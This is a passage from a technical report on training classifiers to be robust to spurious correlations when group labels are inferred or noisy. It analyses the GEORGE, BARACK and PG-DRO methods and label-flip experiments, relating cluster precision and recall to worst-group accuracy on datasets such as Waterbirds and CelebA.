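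For waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, $r$ would have to be below 0.06% to keep $r/q$ under 0.05. In the BARACK experiments, the predictor was wrong on 8.5% of its worst group in that dataset. Sohoni and colleagues call the bound relatively weak unless the predictor is nearly optimal. When they combine it with a standard bound on the predictor's error, the resulting guarantee is slightly worse than the one for running group DRO on only the examples with group labels. But BARACK always outperformed that alternative in their experiments, so these worst-case bounds are a poor way to rank methods.

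The BARACK paper also gives a more favourable result, which requires the predictor's mistakes to be random in the sense that, once an example's true group is known, its predicted group carries no further information about the loss. Worst-group risk is then at most that of the best average-loss model, plus sampling error, which matches the guarantee for ERM. The same condition reduced the bound for the landbirds from 37.8% to 11.1%.

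Sohoni and colleagues call the condition very strong, and they tested how much it matters. They flipped true group labels at random until they had the same pattern of errors as the predicted labels, then trained group DRO with each set of labels. Worst-group accuracy was similar in most cases, but on U-MNIST with few group labels, the predictor's errors did more harm than the random ones. The test covers only a predictor trained on true group labels. Clustering algorithms don't have these labels, so their errors may be less random.

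### GEORGE's guarantee for Gaussian groups

The theory behind GEORGE assumes more about the data and reaches a stronger conclusion. Sohoni and colleagues assume that each example has a list of binary attributes, such as species and background, and that each combination of values is a subclass, or group. Given the attributes, the example's hidden features follow a Gaussian distribution, and a fixed function turns those features into an image. The class label depends on only some of the attributes.

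A two-feature example shows why ERM fails in this model. In the positive class, the common group is centred at (4, 4) and the rare group at (−4, 2). In the negative class, the centres are (−4, −4) and (4, −2). A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the features and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero.

ERM with a limit on the size of the weights gives both features about equal weight, which moves the two common centres as far from the boundary as possible. But the features of the rare positive group then add up to −4 + 2 = −2, which is on the wrong side. Group DRO instead finds weights in the ratio −1 to 4, which give 12 for both positive centres and −12 for both negative ones. Sohoni and colleagues shrink the rare groups and the spread of every group around its centre together. In the limit, worst-group accuracy goes to zero for ERM and to one for group DRO.

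To run group DRO without group labels, their theory uses soft assignments. Each example contributes to the loss of every group in its class, with the weight

$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid y)}=\frac{P(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid y)},$$

where $c$ is the group and $y$ the class that contains it. This is the lift at a single point. If a landbird is as likely to be on water as on land, and 5% of landbirds are on water, its weight is 10 in the loss for birds on water and 0.53 in the loss for birds on land.

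Lemma 1 in the GEORGE paper states that the weighted average loss over the class is an unbiased estimate of the group's average loss, and that the difference between them shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. The reason is that the weight cancels the density of the class and leaves that of the group:

$$\int w(x,c)\,\ell(x)\,p(x\mid y)\,dx=\int \ell(x)\,p(x\mid c)\,dx.$$

Hard clusters do not have this property. Where two groups overlap, a hard boundary assigns each ambiguous example to one side, and collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias.

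The true densities are unknown, so a method has to estimate them. Lemma 2 limits the damage. If the estimated distribution of every class and every group is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and the loss never exceeds $M$, the error in a group's estimated loss is at most

$$\frac{3M}{\hat\pi_{\min}}\,\varepsilon+O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\hat\pi_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the smallest group. For a share of 1.2%, as in Waterbirds, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about 257 when $M=1$. Keeping that term below 0.05 would require $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.0002. The proof also works with the group's share of its own class, about 5%, which lowers the factor to 60, but even then $\varepsilon$ could not exceed 0.0008.

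Theorem 1 removes the need to assume a small $\varepsilon$ by assuming that every group is a distinct Gaussian. Its proof has four steps:

1. A published algorithm learns a mixture of Gaussians to within a total variation distance of order $1/\sqrt n$, given the correct number of groups.
2. If the estimated mixture is close enough to the true one, each estimated group is also close to a true group.
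3. Lemma 2 turns this closeness into a small error in each group's loss.
4. A standard result extends the conclusion from one fixed classifier to all the classifiers that training could choose, provided the loss and the classifier change smoothly and the parameters are bounded.

With high probability, the worst-group risk then exceeds the best possible by at most $\tilde O(1/\sqrt n)$. Group DRO with the true labels has the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

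However, the guarantee gives only a rate, not a size, because the second step involves a constant that depends on the true mixture, and the proof shows that this constant exists without giving its value. The first step needs on the order of $kd^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples for $k$ groups in $d$ dimensions. One set of pretrained features that Sohoni and colleagues clustered has 2,048 dimensions. With two groups, $kd^2$ alone is then 8.4 million, while Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. Compressing the features reduces $d$ but doesn't ensure that the compressed groups are Gaussian.

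The theorem also requires access to the hidden features, but GEORGE has only the features of a trained network. Sohoni and colleagues caution that a small total variation error is a strong requirement and hard to ensure in practice, except in special cases such as Gaussian mixtures.

The method they tested differs from the one in the theorem in other ways too. The proof needs half of the data for finding the groups and the other half for training, but GEORGE uses all of the data for both. The theorem requires soft cluster assignments, while the experiments used hard ones, which had worked better in preliminary tests. Sohoni and colleagues added the soft-assignment condition in the 2022 revision; the 2020 conference version stated the result for GEORGE without it. The theorem is therefore evidence that this kind of method can succeed under ideal conditions, but it does not give the worst-group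 accuracy for a clustering of known precision and recall.

### Whether an accuracy gap makes a group easy to find

Without the Gaussian assumption, the case for clustering rests on GEORGE's argument that an accuracy gap between two groups implies a difference in their features. The total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions is at least as large as the accuracy gap, because the probability that the features lead to a correct prediction differs between the groups by exactly that gap.

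Sohoni and colleagues illustrate the argument with two groups of equal size in the same class. The model is right on 90% of one and 60% of the other. Splitting the class into correct and incorrect predictions gives a crude clustering, in which the second group makes up 80% of the incorrect cluster.

This result depends largely on the groups being equal in size. If the second group is only 5% of the class and the accuracy gap is still 30 points, that group makes up 17% of the mistakes, because 10% of the large group is more examples than 40% of the small one. Guessing the group from whether the prediction was correct would then be right for 87.5% of the examples, which is worse than the 95% from always guessing the majority.

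The argument is also limited because it concerns accuracy on the training data. A network that fits every training image, as the 2019 Waterbirds model did, has no gap in training accuracy, so the argument applies only to the features of new images.

Even a large distance does not guarantee that an algorithm can find the groups without labels. Suppose the features of two equally large groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and their centres are two standard deviations apart. A model whose boundary lies halfway between the centres correctly classifies 84% of one group and 16% of the other. The accuracy gap and the distance are both 68 points, yet the combined data has a single peak, so an algorithm that separates clusters at low-density regions would find only one. Fitting two Gaussians could recover the groups, but only because the example satisfies the assumption of Theorem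 1.

GEORGE's results in the 2022 revision confirm that a large accuracy gap can occur alongside poor clusters. On CelebA, the ERM model was right on 95.7% of all faces but only 40.3% of the worst group. The best match that Sohoni and colleagues report for blond men, reached in every run, had 88% recall but only 14% precision, which is a little over twice blond men's share of the blond class. On U-MNIST, the accuracy gap was about 5 points, a tenth as large. Yet in 80% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster for the rare digit eight with at least 54% precision and 74% recall, and eights made up only 1.2% of their class.

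The choice of network also matters. On U-MNIST, a small convolutional network separated the digits clearly in its feature space, while a fully connected network separated them much less. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced the ERM features for CelebA with those of BiT, a pretrained image model, precision for blond men rose from 14% to 93%, while recall fell from 88% to 68%.

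## How wrong group labels weaken robust training

The bounds in the previous section cover the worst case, in which all the mistakes in a cluster may fall on one group. To estimate the usual effect of impure clusters, we first assume that clustering errors are random, so the minority examples in each cluster are typical of their group. The calculations below are this report's own unless credited to a paper.

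### The loss of a mixed cluster

Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of landbirds on water and 2% of landbirds on land. Group DRO does not have these figures, only the average loss in each cluster. If landbirds on water make up 19% of a cluster and the rest are landbirds on land, the cluster's error rate is

$$0.19\times0.40+0.81\times0.02=0.092.$$

If waterbirds are harder to recognise and one of their clusters has an error rate of 10%, group DRO will shift weight to that cluster rather than the one with 9.2%, even though the worst true group is among the landbirds.

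When the mixed cluster does receive extra weight, the effect is better than a precision of 0.19 suggests. Landbirds on water account for 82% of the cluster's mistakes, so the pressure to correct mistakes acts mostly on them. However, that pressure fades while their error rate is still high. If training lowers the cluster's error rate to 5% and the rate for the cluster's majority group stays at 2%, the rate for landbirds on water is still 18%.

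Reweighting whole clusters also has a limit. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss and under some technical conditions, the model that group DRO produces also minimises a weighted average of the group losses for some fixed set of weights. When clusters replace groups, no set of weights can raise the minority's share of its class above its share in its purest cluster. At a precision of 0.19, landbirds on water cannot make up more than 19% of the weighted landbirds. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem is only a guide for neural networks.

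### Balancing impure clusters

Balanced sampling fixes the weights in advance, which makes the composition of the training data easy to calculate. Take a class with minority share $m$, split into two clusters, one of which captures the minority with precision $p$ and recall $r$. That cluster holds minority examples amounting to $mr$ of the class, so its total size is $mr/p$. The other cluster has size $1-mr/p$ and contains the missed minority examples, $m(1-r)$. If half of the sample comes from each cluster, the minority's share becomes

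$$s=\frac p2+\frac{m(1-r)}{2\,(1-mr/p)}.$$

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) derive the special case where the only errors are random flips of the attribute label.

For $m=0.05$, $p=0.5$ and $r=0.8$, the minority rises from 5% of the class to about 26%. True labels would raise it to 50%. The table varies precision and recall separately, with $m$ still at 0.05.

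| Precision | Recall | Minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 25.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 38.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.8 | 50.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 27.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 26.3% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 25.0% |

Precision almost entirely determines the share. Higher recall lowers it slightly, because it takes minority examples out of the other cluster without changing the small cluster's composition.

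This is the opposite of the result from the worst-case bounds, where missing examples caused most of the harm. The results differ because the minority's share counts repeats of one minority example the same as different examples. Suppose there are 1,000 landbirds, 50 of them on water, and training draws 1,000 images per pass. With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.2, the same 10 birds on water appear about 25 times each, while the other 40 appear about once every two passes. With the same precision and a recall of 0.8, 40 birds on water appear about six times each. The minority's share is nearly the same, but a network can memorise 10 photographs more easily than 40. If the method balances by discarding examples, a recall of 0.2 leaves only 40 landbirds to train on, while a recall of 0.8 leaves 160.

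Precision matters more when the clustering has found enough varied minority examples, and recall matters more when it has found only a few or when the ones it missed differ from those it found. In practice the two often change together. If a cluster always contains 80 birds, halving its recall from 0.8 to 0.4 also halves its precision from 0.5 to 0.25, and the share after balancing drops to 14%.

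Extra weight can make up for some of the lost precision. In the first example, balancing gives each bird in the small cluster 11.5 times the weight of a bird in the large one. A factor of 40 would raise the minority's share from 26% to 39%. The share can approach 50%, the precision of the small cluster, but cannot exceed it. The landbirds on land in the small cluster get the same extra weight, so a few dozen arbitrary birds come to represent the majority.

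### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 40 of the 50 landbirds on water are on open sea and 10 are by wooded ponds. A clustering finds 40 of the 50 with a precision of 0.5. The 10 it misses could be a random mix of both kinds or exactly the 10 by ponds. Precision, recall and purity are the same in both cases.

If the errors are random, the small cluster will contain about eight of the pond birds, and balancing raises their share of the landbirds from 1% to about 5%. If the clustering misses all ten, their share falls to about 0.5%. This systematic error therefore reverses the correction for one kind of minority example, where random errors would only weaken it. Group DRO would not detect the problem either, because misclassifying four of the ten pond birds would add only 0.4 points to the error rate of the large cluster of 920 birds.

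Labels can also be systematically wrong because they describe a different attribute from the one the model relies on. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help because the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared in different proportions in images of men and women.

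Alloula and colleagues imitate this situation in four datasets of images and text. The spurious link holds for 95% of examples in one subgroup and 80% in the other, so the examples that break it make up 5% and 20% of the subgroups, or 12.5% overall. Groups formed from the class and the subgroup are all the same size, so balancing them changes nothing. Group DRO could raise the share of examples that break the link to at most 20%, by putting all its weight on the second subgroup. Of the 15 groupings they tried with reweighting methods, some gave large improvements over ERM and others did worse. They attribute the difference to how closely the training data, once reweighted by each grouping, can match test data without the spurious link.

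A systematic error is less harmful if it mainly lowers precision. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a lipstick label in CelebA, group DRO still performed well. Few men wear lipstick, so the group of blond people without lipstick probably included almost all the blond men, along with some blond women. This error adds majority examples to the minority's group but leaves out few blond men.

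### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The most detailed test of random errors is by Stromberg and colleagues. They trained a network in the usual way and then retrained only its last layer, on half of the validation set, with the groups balanced. Before retraining, they flipped each example's attribute label with a fixed probability between 0% and 20%. The class labels stayed correct. (Wrong class labels do a different kind of damage, because they fill the set of misclassified examples with mislabelled majority ones.)

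The next table gives mean worst-group accuracy when they balanced the groups by discarding examples. The two middle columns are calculated from the group sizes in the paper.

| Flipped labels | CelebA: precision for blond men | CelebA: men's share of the blond class after balancing | CelebA: worst-group accuracy | MultiNLI: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 86.05% | 73.19% |
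| 5% | 55% | 27% | 84.05% | 67.96% |
| 10% | 36% | 19% | 83.00% | 65.94% |
| 15% | 26% | 14% | 81.67% | 64.93% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 78.83% | 65.31% |

A small error rate greatly lowers precision because women outnumber men by almost 16 to 1 in the blond class. Flipping 5% of the labels moves nearly as many women into the men's group as there are men in it.

On CelebA, making 20% of the gender labels wrong removed more than 60% of what those labels added to worst-group accuracy. Retraining with the two classes balanced, which requires no gender labels, reached 74.50%. Correct gender labels added 11.55 points to that, and labels with 20% errors added 4.33. The errors seem less harmful when the baseline is retraining without any balancing, which gave 44.28%. Labels with 20% errors closed 83% of the gap between that baseline and the result with correct labels, but much of that gain was available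 from class balancing alone.

On MultiNLI, balancing the classes made almost no difference, so the whole gain depended on the attribute labels. Flipping 5% of them removed two thirds of the gain, and flipping 15% removed all of it. The minority groups are also rarer than in CelebA. Pairs with a negation word make up 2.2% of the examples where the second sentence follows from the first and 2.9% of the neutral ones. At 5% noise, precision for these two groups would be only about 30% and 36%.

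Waterbirds showed no decline, with 92.14% for correct labels and 92.44% at 20% noise, because each class in its validation set is already split evenly between land and water. Balancing had nothing to correct, so the result is weak evidence of how wrong labels would affect training on the original, unbalanced images. CivilComments did not decline either. Balancing toxic against non-toxic comments gave 81.56%, slightly more than balancing the true groups.

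Weighting the groups instead of discarding examples produced a similar decline on CelebA, from 86.11% to 78.72%. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the two methods have identical worst-group accuracy with unlimited data, a squared loss and groups that are symmetric clouds of the same shape. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the accuracy of both methods falls smoothly to that of ERM. All the experiments used the other half of the validation set, which had correct labels, to choose the hyperparameters. Without any correct labels, accuracy could fall further.

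The same paper proposes a method, RAD-UW, that infers the minority from the mistakes of a heavily regularised linear classifier. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.51% on CelebA and 68.53% on MultiNLI. Weighting by the datasets' own group labels gave 82.55% and 69.21% when 5% of those labels were wrong, so the inferred groups were about as useful as labels with that error rate. The comparison favours RAD-UW somewhat because Stromberg and colleagues tuned its weighting factor, while the other method used the inverse of each group's frequency. As the balancing example showed, a larger factor can make up for low precision.

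Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, tested random errors in groups that a method infers for itself. Their method uses image features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. It works in three steps:

1. Remove the directions in the features that correspond to the class names, such as "waterbird", and train a linear classifier on what is left. This classifier has to rely more on the background, so its mistakes are mostly images that break the usual link.
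2. Treat the mistakes in each class as the minority, and train a second linear classifier to predict the inferred group, with a correction for how common each group is.
3. Add up the second classifier's weights for the groups in each class, which gives a classifier for the class itself.

To test the effect of noise, Zhu and colleagues randomly reassigned the group labels of a percentage of training examples within each class. They report that worst-group accuracy remained high when this percentage was below 10%. With two inferred groups per class, about half of the reassigned examples keep their original label by chance, so 10% noise changes only about 5% of the labels. The test is still substantial, because in a class with a 5% minority, that much noise would halve the precision of perfect minority labels.

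Another experiment in the paper varies the quality of the group labels but keeps the second classifier's training loss the same. All figures are worst-group accuracies with the CLIP ResNet-50 model.

| Source of the group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, class-name directions left in | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| First classifier, class-name directions removed | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
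| True labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Better labels improved accuracy by 21.1 points on CelebA, but replacing them with perfect ones added only 0.4. On Waterbirds, the better labels were far from perfect, with a recall of 80.4% for the worst group (45 of the 56 waterbirds on land) and a precision of 44.3%. The precision may be understated, because Zhu and colleagues measure it over all inferred minority groups, where correctly identified landbirds on water would count as errors.

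Wrong group labels also weaken methods that are not designed to improve worst-group accuracy. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class and uses demographic labels to keep the result fair. On a dataset of faces, a measure of the gap in error rates between groups rose from 15.73% to 38.48% when half of those labels were wrong.

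### Probabilistic group labels

Group assignments from a clustering or a classifier are often uncertain, and hard labels discard that uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) introduces PG-DRO, a method that keeps it. PG-DRO trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute, usually from a small set of examples with group labels, then divides each training example among the groups in its class according to the predicted probabilities. This resembles GEORGE's soft weights, but the probabilities come from a classifier instead of a mixture of Gaussians.

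Let $\hat Q_{ig}$ be the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and let $\tilde n_g=\sum_i\hat Q_{ig}$ be the estimated size of the group. PG-DRO minimises

$$\max_g\left\{\frac1{\tilde n_g}\sum_i\hat Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}.$$

The second term, with a tunable constant $C$, gives small groups more priority because a model is more likely to overfit them. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method is the same as group DRO with hard labels, so an overconfident attribute classifier removes most of the benefit.

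Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 landbirds beside wooded ponds a 20% chance of being on water, and 20 of them really are. Hard labels would put all 100 in the land group. With PG-DRO, each bird also contributes a fifth of its loss to the water group, so that group's loss includes part of the loss from the 20 birds that belong there.

But the contribution is still diluted. If the model is wrong on those 20 birds and right on the other 80, the 100 birds add an error rate of 20% to the water group, although the error rate on the 20 that belong there is 100%. The probabilities have to be higher for the birds that are actually on water, as well as correct on average.

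Ghosal and Li compared hard and probabilistic labels for several ways of predicting the attribute. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Attribute classifier | Group labels used | Waterbirds: hard | Waterbirds: probabilistic | CelebA: hard | CelebA: probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Supervised | 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
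| Semi-supervised | Validation set | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised | 5% of validation set | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Zero-shot | None | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Probabilistic labels did better than hard labels in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. Over three training runs with the whole validation set, the standard deviation of PG-DRO's accuracy was 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA, so the gain is clearer on Waterbirds. However, the four hard-label results in the semi-supervised rows are identical to those Ghosal and Li quote from an earlier paper on a method called SSA. Differences in tuning could therefore explain part of the gain in those rows, which makes the supervised rows better evidence.

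The gain was larger on synthetic data designed to encourage a model to use the spurious attribute instead of the feature that determines the class. Ghosal and Li generated 4,000 points, 95% of which followed the spurious link, and trained the attribute classifier on 100 labelled points. The classifier was uncertain about some minority examples. Worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with hard labels and 90.8% with probabilistic ones.

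PG-DRO also did at least as well as group DRO with true group labels for every training example, reaching 91.0% against 90.7% on Waterbirds and 73.6% against 69.1% on CivilComments. The Waterbirds difference is well within the variation between runs. Ghosal and Li point out that some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, so even the true label can describe the image poorly.

Another approach is to estimate how unreliable the group labels are and account for this in training, much as Wang and colleagues did in 2020. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) uses CLIP to estimate the error rate of the existing labels. It also tests the simpler option of training on group labels predicted by CLIP, but notes that this does not guarantee fairness when the labels are noisy.

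## Measured cluster agreement and measured worst-group accuracy

Deliberately flipping labels shows how a known amount of random error affects robust training. Clustering algorithms make different kinds of errors, so the formulas also need testing on experiments that measured both cluster agreement and the resulting worst-group accuracy. The 2020 GEORGE experiments measured both for five sets of clusters, ranging from barely informative to almost perfect.

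### The GEORGE experiments

Sohoni and colleagues compared ERM, GEORGE, and group DRO with the true groups on four datasets. They repeated each comparison with ten random seeds, or five on CelebA. They chose GEORGE's features and number of clusters by the silhouette score, which requires no group labels and is high when examples lie closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered images by a single number, which measures how far an image's features lie from the decision boundary and on which side. Sohoni and colleagues admit that this comes close to grouping together the images that the network got wrong. On U-MNIST and ISIC, GEORGE clustered a two-dimensional compression of the features.

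A second CelebA run clustered the features of BiT, a pretrained image model. It trained the same second-stage network with the same hyperparameters, so the two runs differ only in their clusters.

The next table shows the agreement figures alongside the results. Lift and gap closed are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. Gap closed is the gain over ERM divided by the gain from true labels. The two results columns show worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where they show AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one from the group.

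| Group | Precision | Recall | Lift | ERM | GEORGE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.19 | 0.91 | 3.8 | 63.3% | 76.2% | about 46% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.33 | 0.93 | 6.6 | 63.3% | 76.2% | about 46% |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.14 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 40.3% | 53.7% | 27% |
| CelebA, blond men, BiT features | 0.93 | 0.68 | 15.5 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 96% |
| U-MNIST, eights | 0.54 | 0.74 | 45 | 93.9% | 95.7% | 62% |
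| ISIC, benign without a patch | 0.99 | 0.59 | 2.1 | 0.922 | 0.912 | no gap |
| ISIC, benign with a biopsy | 0.77 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 0.875 | 0.876 | no gap |

Group DRO with true group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on CelebA and 96.8% on U-MNIST. The Waterbirds gap is approximate because it is calculated from the 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, whose hyperparameters were reused for GEORGE.

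The precision and recall figures are thresholds rather than averages. At least one cluster exceeded both thresholds in 80% of runs for the eights, 70% for the biopsy group, and all runs for the other groups. The thresholds also apply to training images, while the results are for test images. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

### What the two CelebA runs show

GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was more than 35 points below that of group DRO with true labels when it used its own features, and 2 points below when it used BiT features. Recall for blond men was lower with BiT features, so the improvement must have come from higher precision or from better clusters in the non-blond class. The BiT clusters separated non-blond men from non-blond women with about 95% accuracy, but those two groups are almost equal in size and ERM already performs fairly well on both.

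The balancing formula from the previous section gives a consistent result. If training drew half of the blond examples from the cluster with the most men, the first clusters would raise the share of men in the blond class from 6% to about 8%. The BiT clusters would raise it to about 47%, and true labels to 50%. GEORGE uses group DRO, which can put more than half of the weight on one cluster, but the share of men still could not exceed that cluster's precision. For the first clusters, that precision is 14% if the threshold is close to the true value.

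The figure of 27% of the gap closed overstates how much the first clusters helped. Sohoni and colleagues also ran group DRO with the two classes as groups, and with random groups of the same sizes as the true ones. They write in an appendix that GEORGE with its own features did poorly on CelebA even compared with these baselines. The gain of 13.4 points over ERM therefore isn't evidence that the clusters helped. Much of it may have come from giving the smaller blond class more weight, since balancing the classes also helped a lot on CelebA in Stromberg and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

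On the other three datasets, BiT's clusters had lower precision and recall for the groups that matter, and worst-group performance was also lower. On the digits, no BiT cluster isolated the eights. Agreement and accuracy thus rose or fell together when the features changed, although the paper gives figures only for CelebA.

A user without group labels would not have known when to switch from ERM features to BiT features. The BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores than the ERM clusters on every dataset, including CelebA, so choosing features by GEORGE's own criterion would have ruled out the ones that led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

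### Useful clusters with low precision, and good clusters without a gain

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9 points even though four out of five images in the best cluster for waterbirds on land could show birds on water. Balanced sampling from these clusters would raise the minority group's share from 5% to about 10% among waterbirds and 17% among landbirds. The clusters contributed to the gain, because GEORGE beat both baselines on this dataset.

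The gain in points on Waterbirds is almost the same as on CelebA with the first clusters, but it closes more of the gap because ERM starts much higher on Waterbirds. Reporting only the gain in points would make the two sets of clusters look equally useful.

On ISIC, by contrast, accurate clusters did not improve the AUROC. Recall for lesions without a patch is low in the table only because GEORGE often divided them into several clusters, which together have a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97. Group DRO with the true patch labels did no better than ERM either, and it did not reduce even the training loss on these lesions by much.

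Sohoni and colleagues suggest that these lesions are inherently harder to classify. Many looked suspicious enough for doctors to order a biopsy. If a model does badly on a group because its examples are hard, rather than because they are rare, changing the group's weight in training cannot help much, however pure the clusters are. ISIC is therefore a counterexample to the claim that purity guarantees a gain, but it doesn't show whether impurity limits the gain.

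### The guarantees compared with the results

The bound for a group spread across many clusters requires the group's precision and recall and the model's error rate in each cluster. Sohoni and colleagues report accuracy on the worst cluster, which puts an upper limit on the error in all the others. Combining these figures gives the lowest accuracy the group could have.

| Group | Accuracy on the worst cluster | Lowest possible accuracy on the group | Measured worst-group accuracy |
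|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 78.3% | 0% | 76.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 78.3% | 32% | 76.2% |
| CelebA, blond men | 70.8% | 0% | 53.7% |
| CelebA, blond men, BiT features | 83.3% | 56% | 87.3% |
| U-MNIST, eights | 93.5% | 65% | 95.7% |

The calculation combines training-set agreement with test-set accuracy, so it assumes that the clusters fit new images as well as they fit the training images. For U-MNIST, it also assumes that the run was one of the 80% that found the eights.

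The guarantee is vacuous for waterbirds on land because the precision of 0.19 is below the worst cluster's error rate of 0.217. It is also vacuous for the first CelebA clusters, for the same reason.

With BiT features, the guaranteed accuracy is 31 points below the measured 87.3%, mostly because of the blond men outside the main cluster. They make up 32% of the group, and the guarantee has to hold even if the model is wrong on all of them. If the model did as well on them as on the others, the guaranteed accuracy would be 82%. The measured accuracy is high enough that the model must have classified many of them correctly.

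### Accuracy on the worst cluster as an estimate

A user without group labels cannot measure worst-group accuracy, so Sohoni and colleagues propose accuracy on the worst cluster (cluster-robust accuracy) as a substitute. They tested it by comparing the two accuracies for the same models.

| Model and clusters | True worst group | Worst cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 63.3% | 76.8% | +13.5 |
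| Waterbirds, GEORGE | 76.2% | 78.3% | +2.1 |
| CelebA, ERM | 40.3% | 56.7% | +16.4 |
| CelebA, GEORGE | 53.7% | 70.8% | +17.1 |
| CelebA, ERM, BiT clusters | 40.3% | 33.9% | −6.4 |
| CelebA, GEORGE with BiT | 87.3% | 83.3% | −4.0 |
| U-MNIST, ERM | 93.9% | 92.3% | −1.6 |
| U-MNIST, GEORGE | 95.7% | 93.5% | −2.2 |

Every worst-cluster estimate is closer to the true worst-group accuracy than overall accuracy is, and overall accuracy is above 90% in all eight rows. Worst-cluster accuracy therefore works as a warning that something is wrong. For ERM on CelebA, it is 56.7%, while overall accuracy is 95.7%.

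The estimate is too high when no cluster consists mainly of the worst group, as on Waterbirds and on CelebA with the first clusters, because easier examples raise the cluster's accuracy. The overestimate on CelebA could have been much larger. If the cluster with the blond men were 14% men, and the ERM model were wrong on 60% of the men but only 5% of the women in it, accuracy on the cluster would be 87%, more than twice the true figure for the men. The measured 56.7% is lower because GEORGE formed the clusters by distance from the decision boundary, which put many women that the model also misclassified in the same cluster as the men.

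Worst-cluster accuracy can instead underestimate worst-group accuracy when a cluster isolates examples that are harder than the worst labelled group. On U-MNIST, GEORGE often found a small cluster of sevens written with a stroke through the stem. Accuracy on this cluster was below 90%, lower than on any true group. The lower figure is arguably more useful here because it reveals a real weakness that accuracy on the labelled groups does not show.

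Sohoni and colleagues also suggest using the change in cluster-robust accuracy to estimate how much a robust method has helped. The estimate is close on CelebA, where the estimated gain from GEORGE is 14.1 points with the first clusters (the true gain is 13.4) and 49.4 with BiT (the true gain is 47.0). It is far too low on Waterbirds, where the estimated gain is 1.5 points, barely distinguishable from noise, and the true gain is 12.9.

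### Choosing when to stop training

GEORGE also uses its clusters to choose which version of the model to keep, so poor clusters can lower the final accuracy even if they do no harm in training. Sohoni and colleagues separated the two effects by choosing the version in other ways while keeping training the same. The figures are for the worst true group in the test set.

| How GEORGE chose the version to keep | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST |
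|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cluster, validation groups weighted as in training | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% |
| Worst cluster, validation groups unweighted | 83.3% | not applicable | 95.7% |
| Worst true group | 83.8% | 54.9% | 96.3% |

On Waterbirds, true validation labels added 7.6 points, about half of the shortfall from the 91.4% reached with true labels in 2019. The purity of the training clusters cannot explain this gain, because the clusters were the same in every row. On CelebA, true validation labels added only 1.2 points, so almost all of the shortfall there came from training.

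Leaving the Waterbirds validation set unweighted helped nearly as much as having its true labels. The set is split evenly between land and water, and by default Sohoni and colleagues weight its images to restore the 95% imbalance. Precision depends heavily on this weighting. The training figures imply that the cluster for waterbirds on land contains 91% of those birds but also about 20% of the waterbirds on water. Those rates give a precision of 0.19 when the minority is 5% of the class and 0.82 when it is half. For landbirds on water, the precision is 0.33 and 0.90, respectively.

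GEORGE's most quoted result, an improvement of "up to 22 points", also comes from the unweighted validation set. It compares GEORGE's 83.3% with 60.7% for ERM chosen by average accuracy on the same set. The result requires a validation set in which the minority is common, which a user may not have.

### Agreement and accuracy across many settings

GEORGE provides only a few comparisons. The revised version of Joshi and colleagues' 2023 benchmark provides many more, because it involved training over 5,000 models. It includes three methods that infer groups: JTT, SPARE and EIIL. SPARE clusters a model's outputs within each class after one or two passes through the data, then balances the clusters by sampling. EIIL looks for the split of the data on which a trained model's outputs are most sensitive to a small rescaling, then runs group DRO on the resulting groups.

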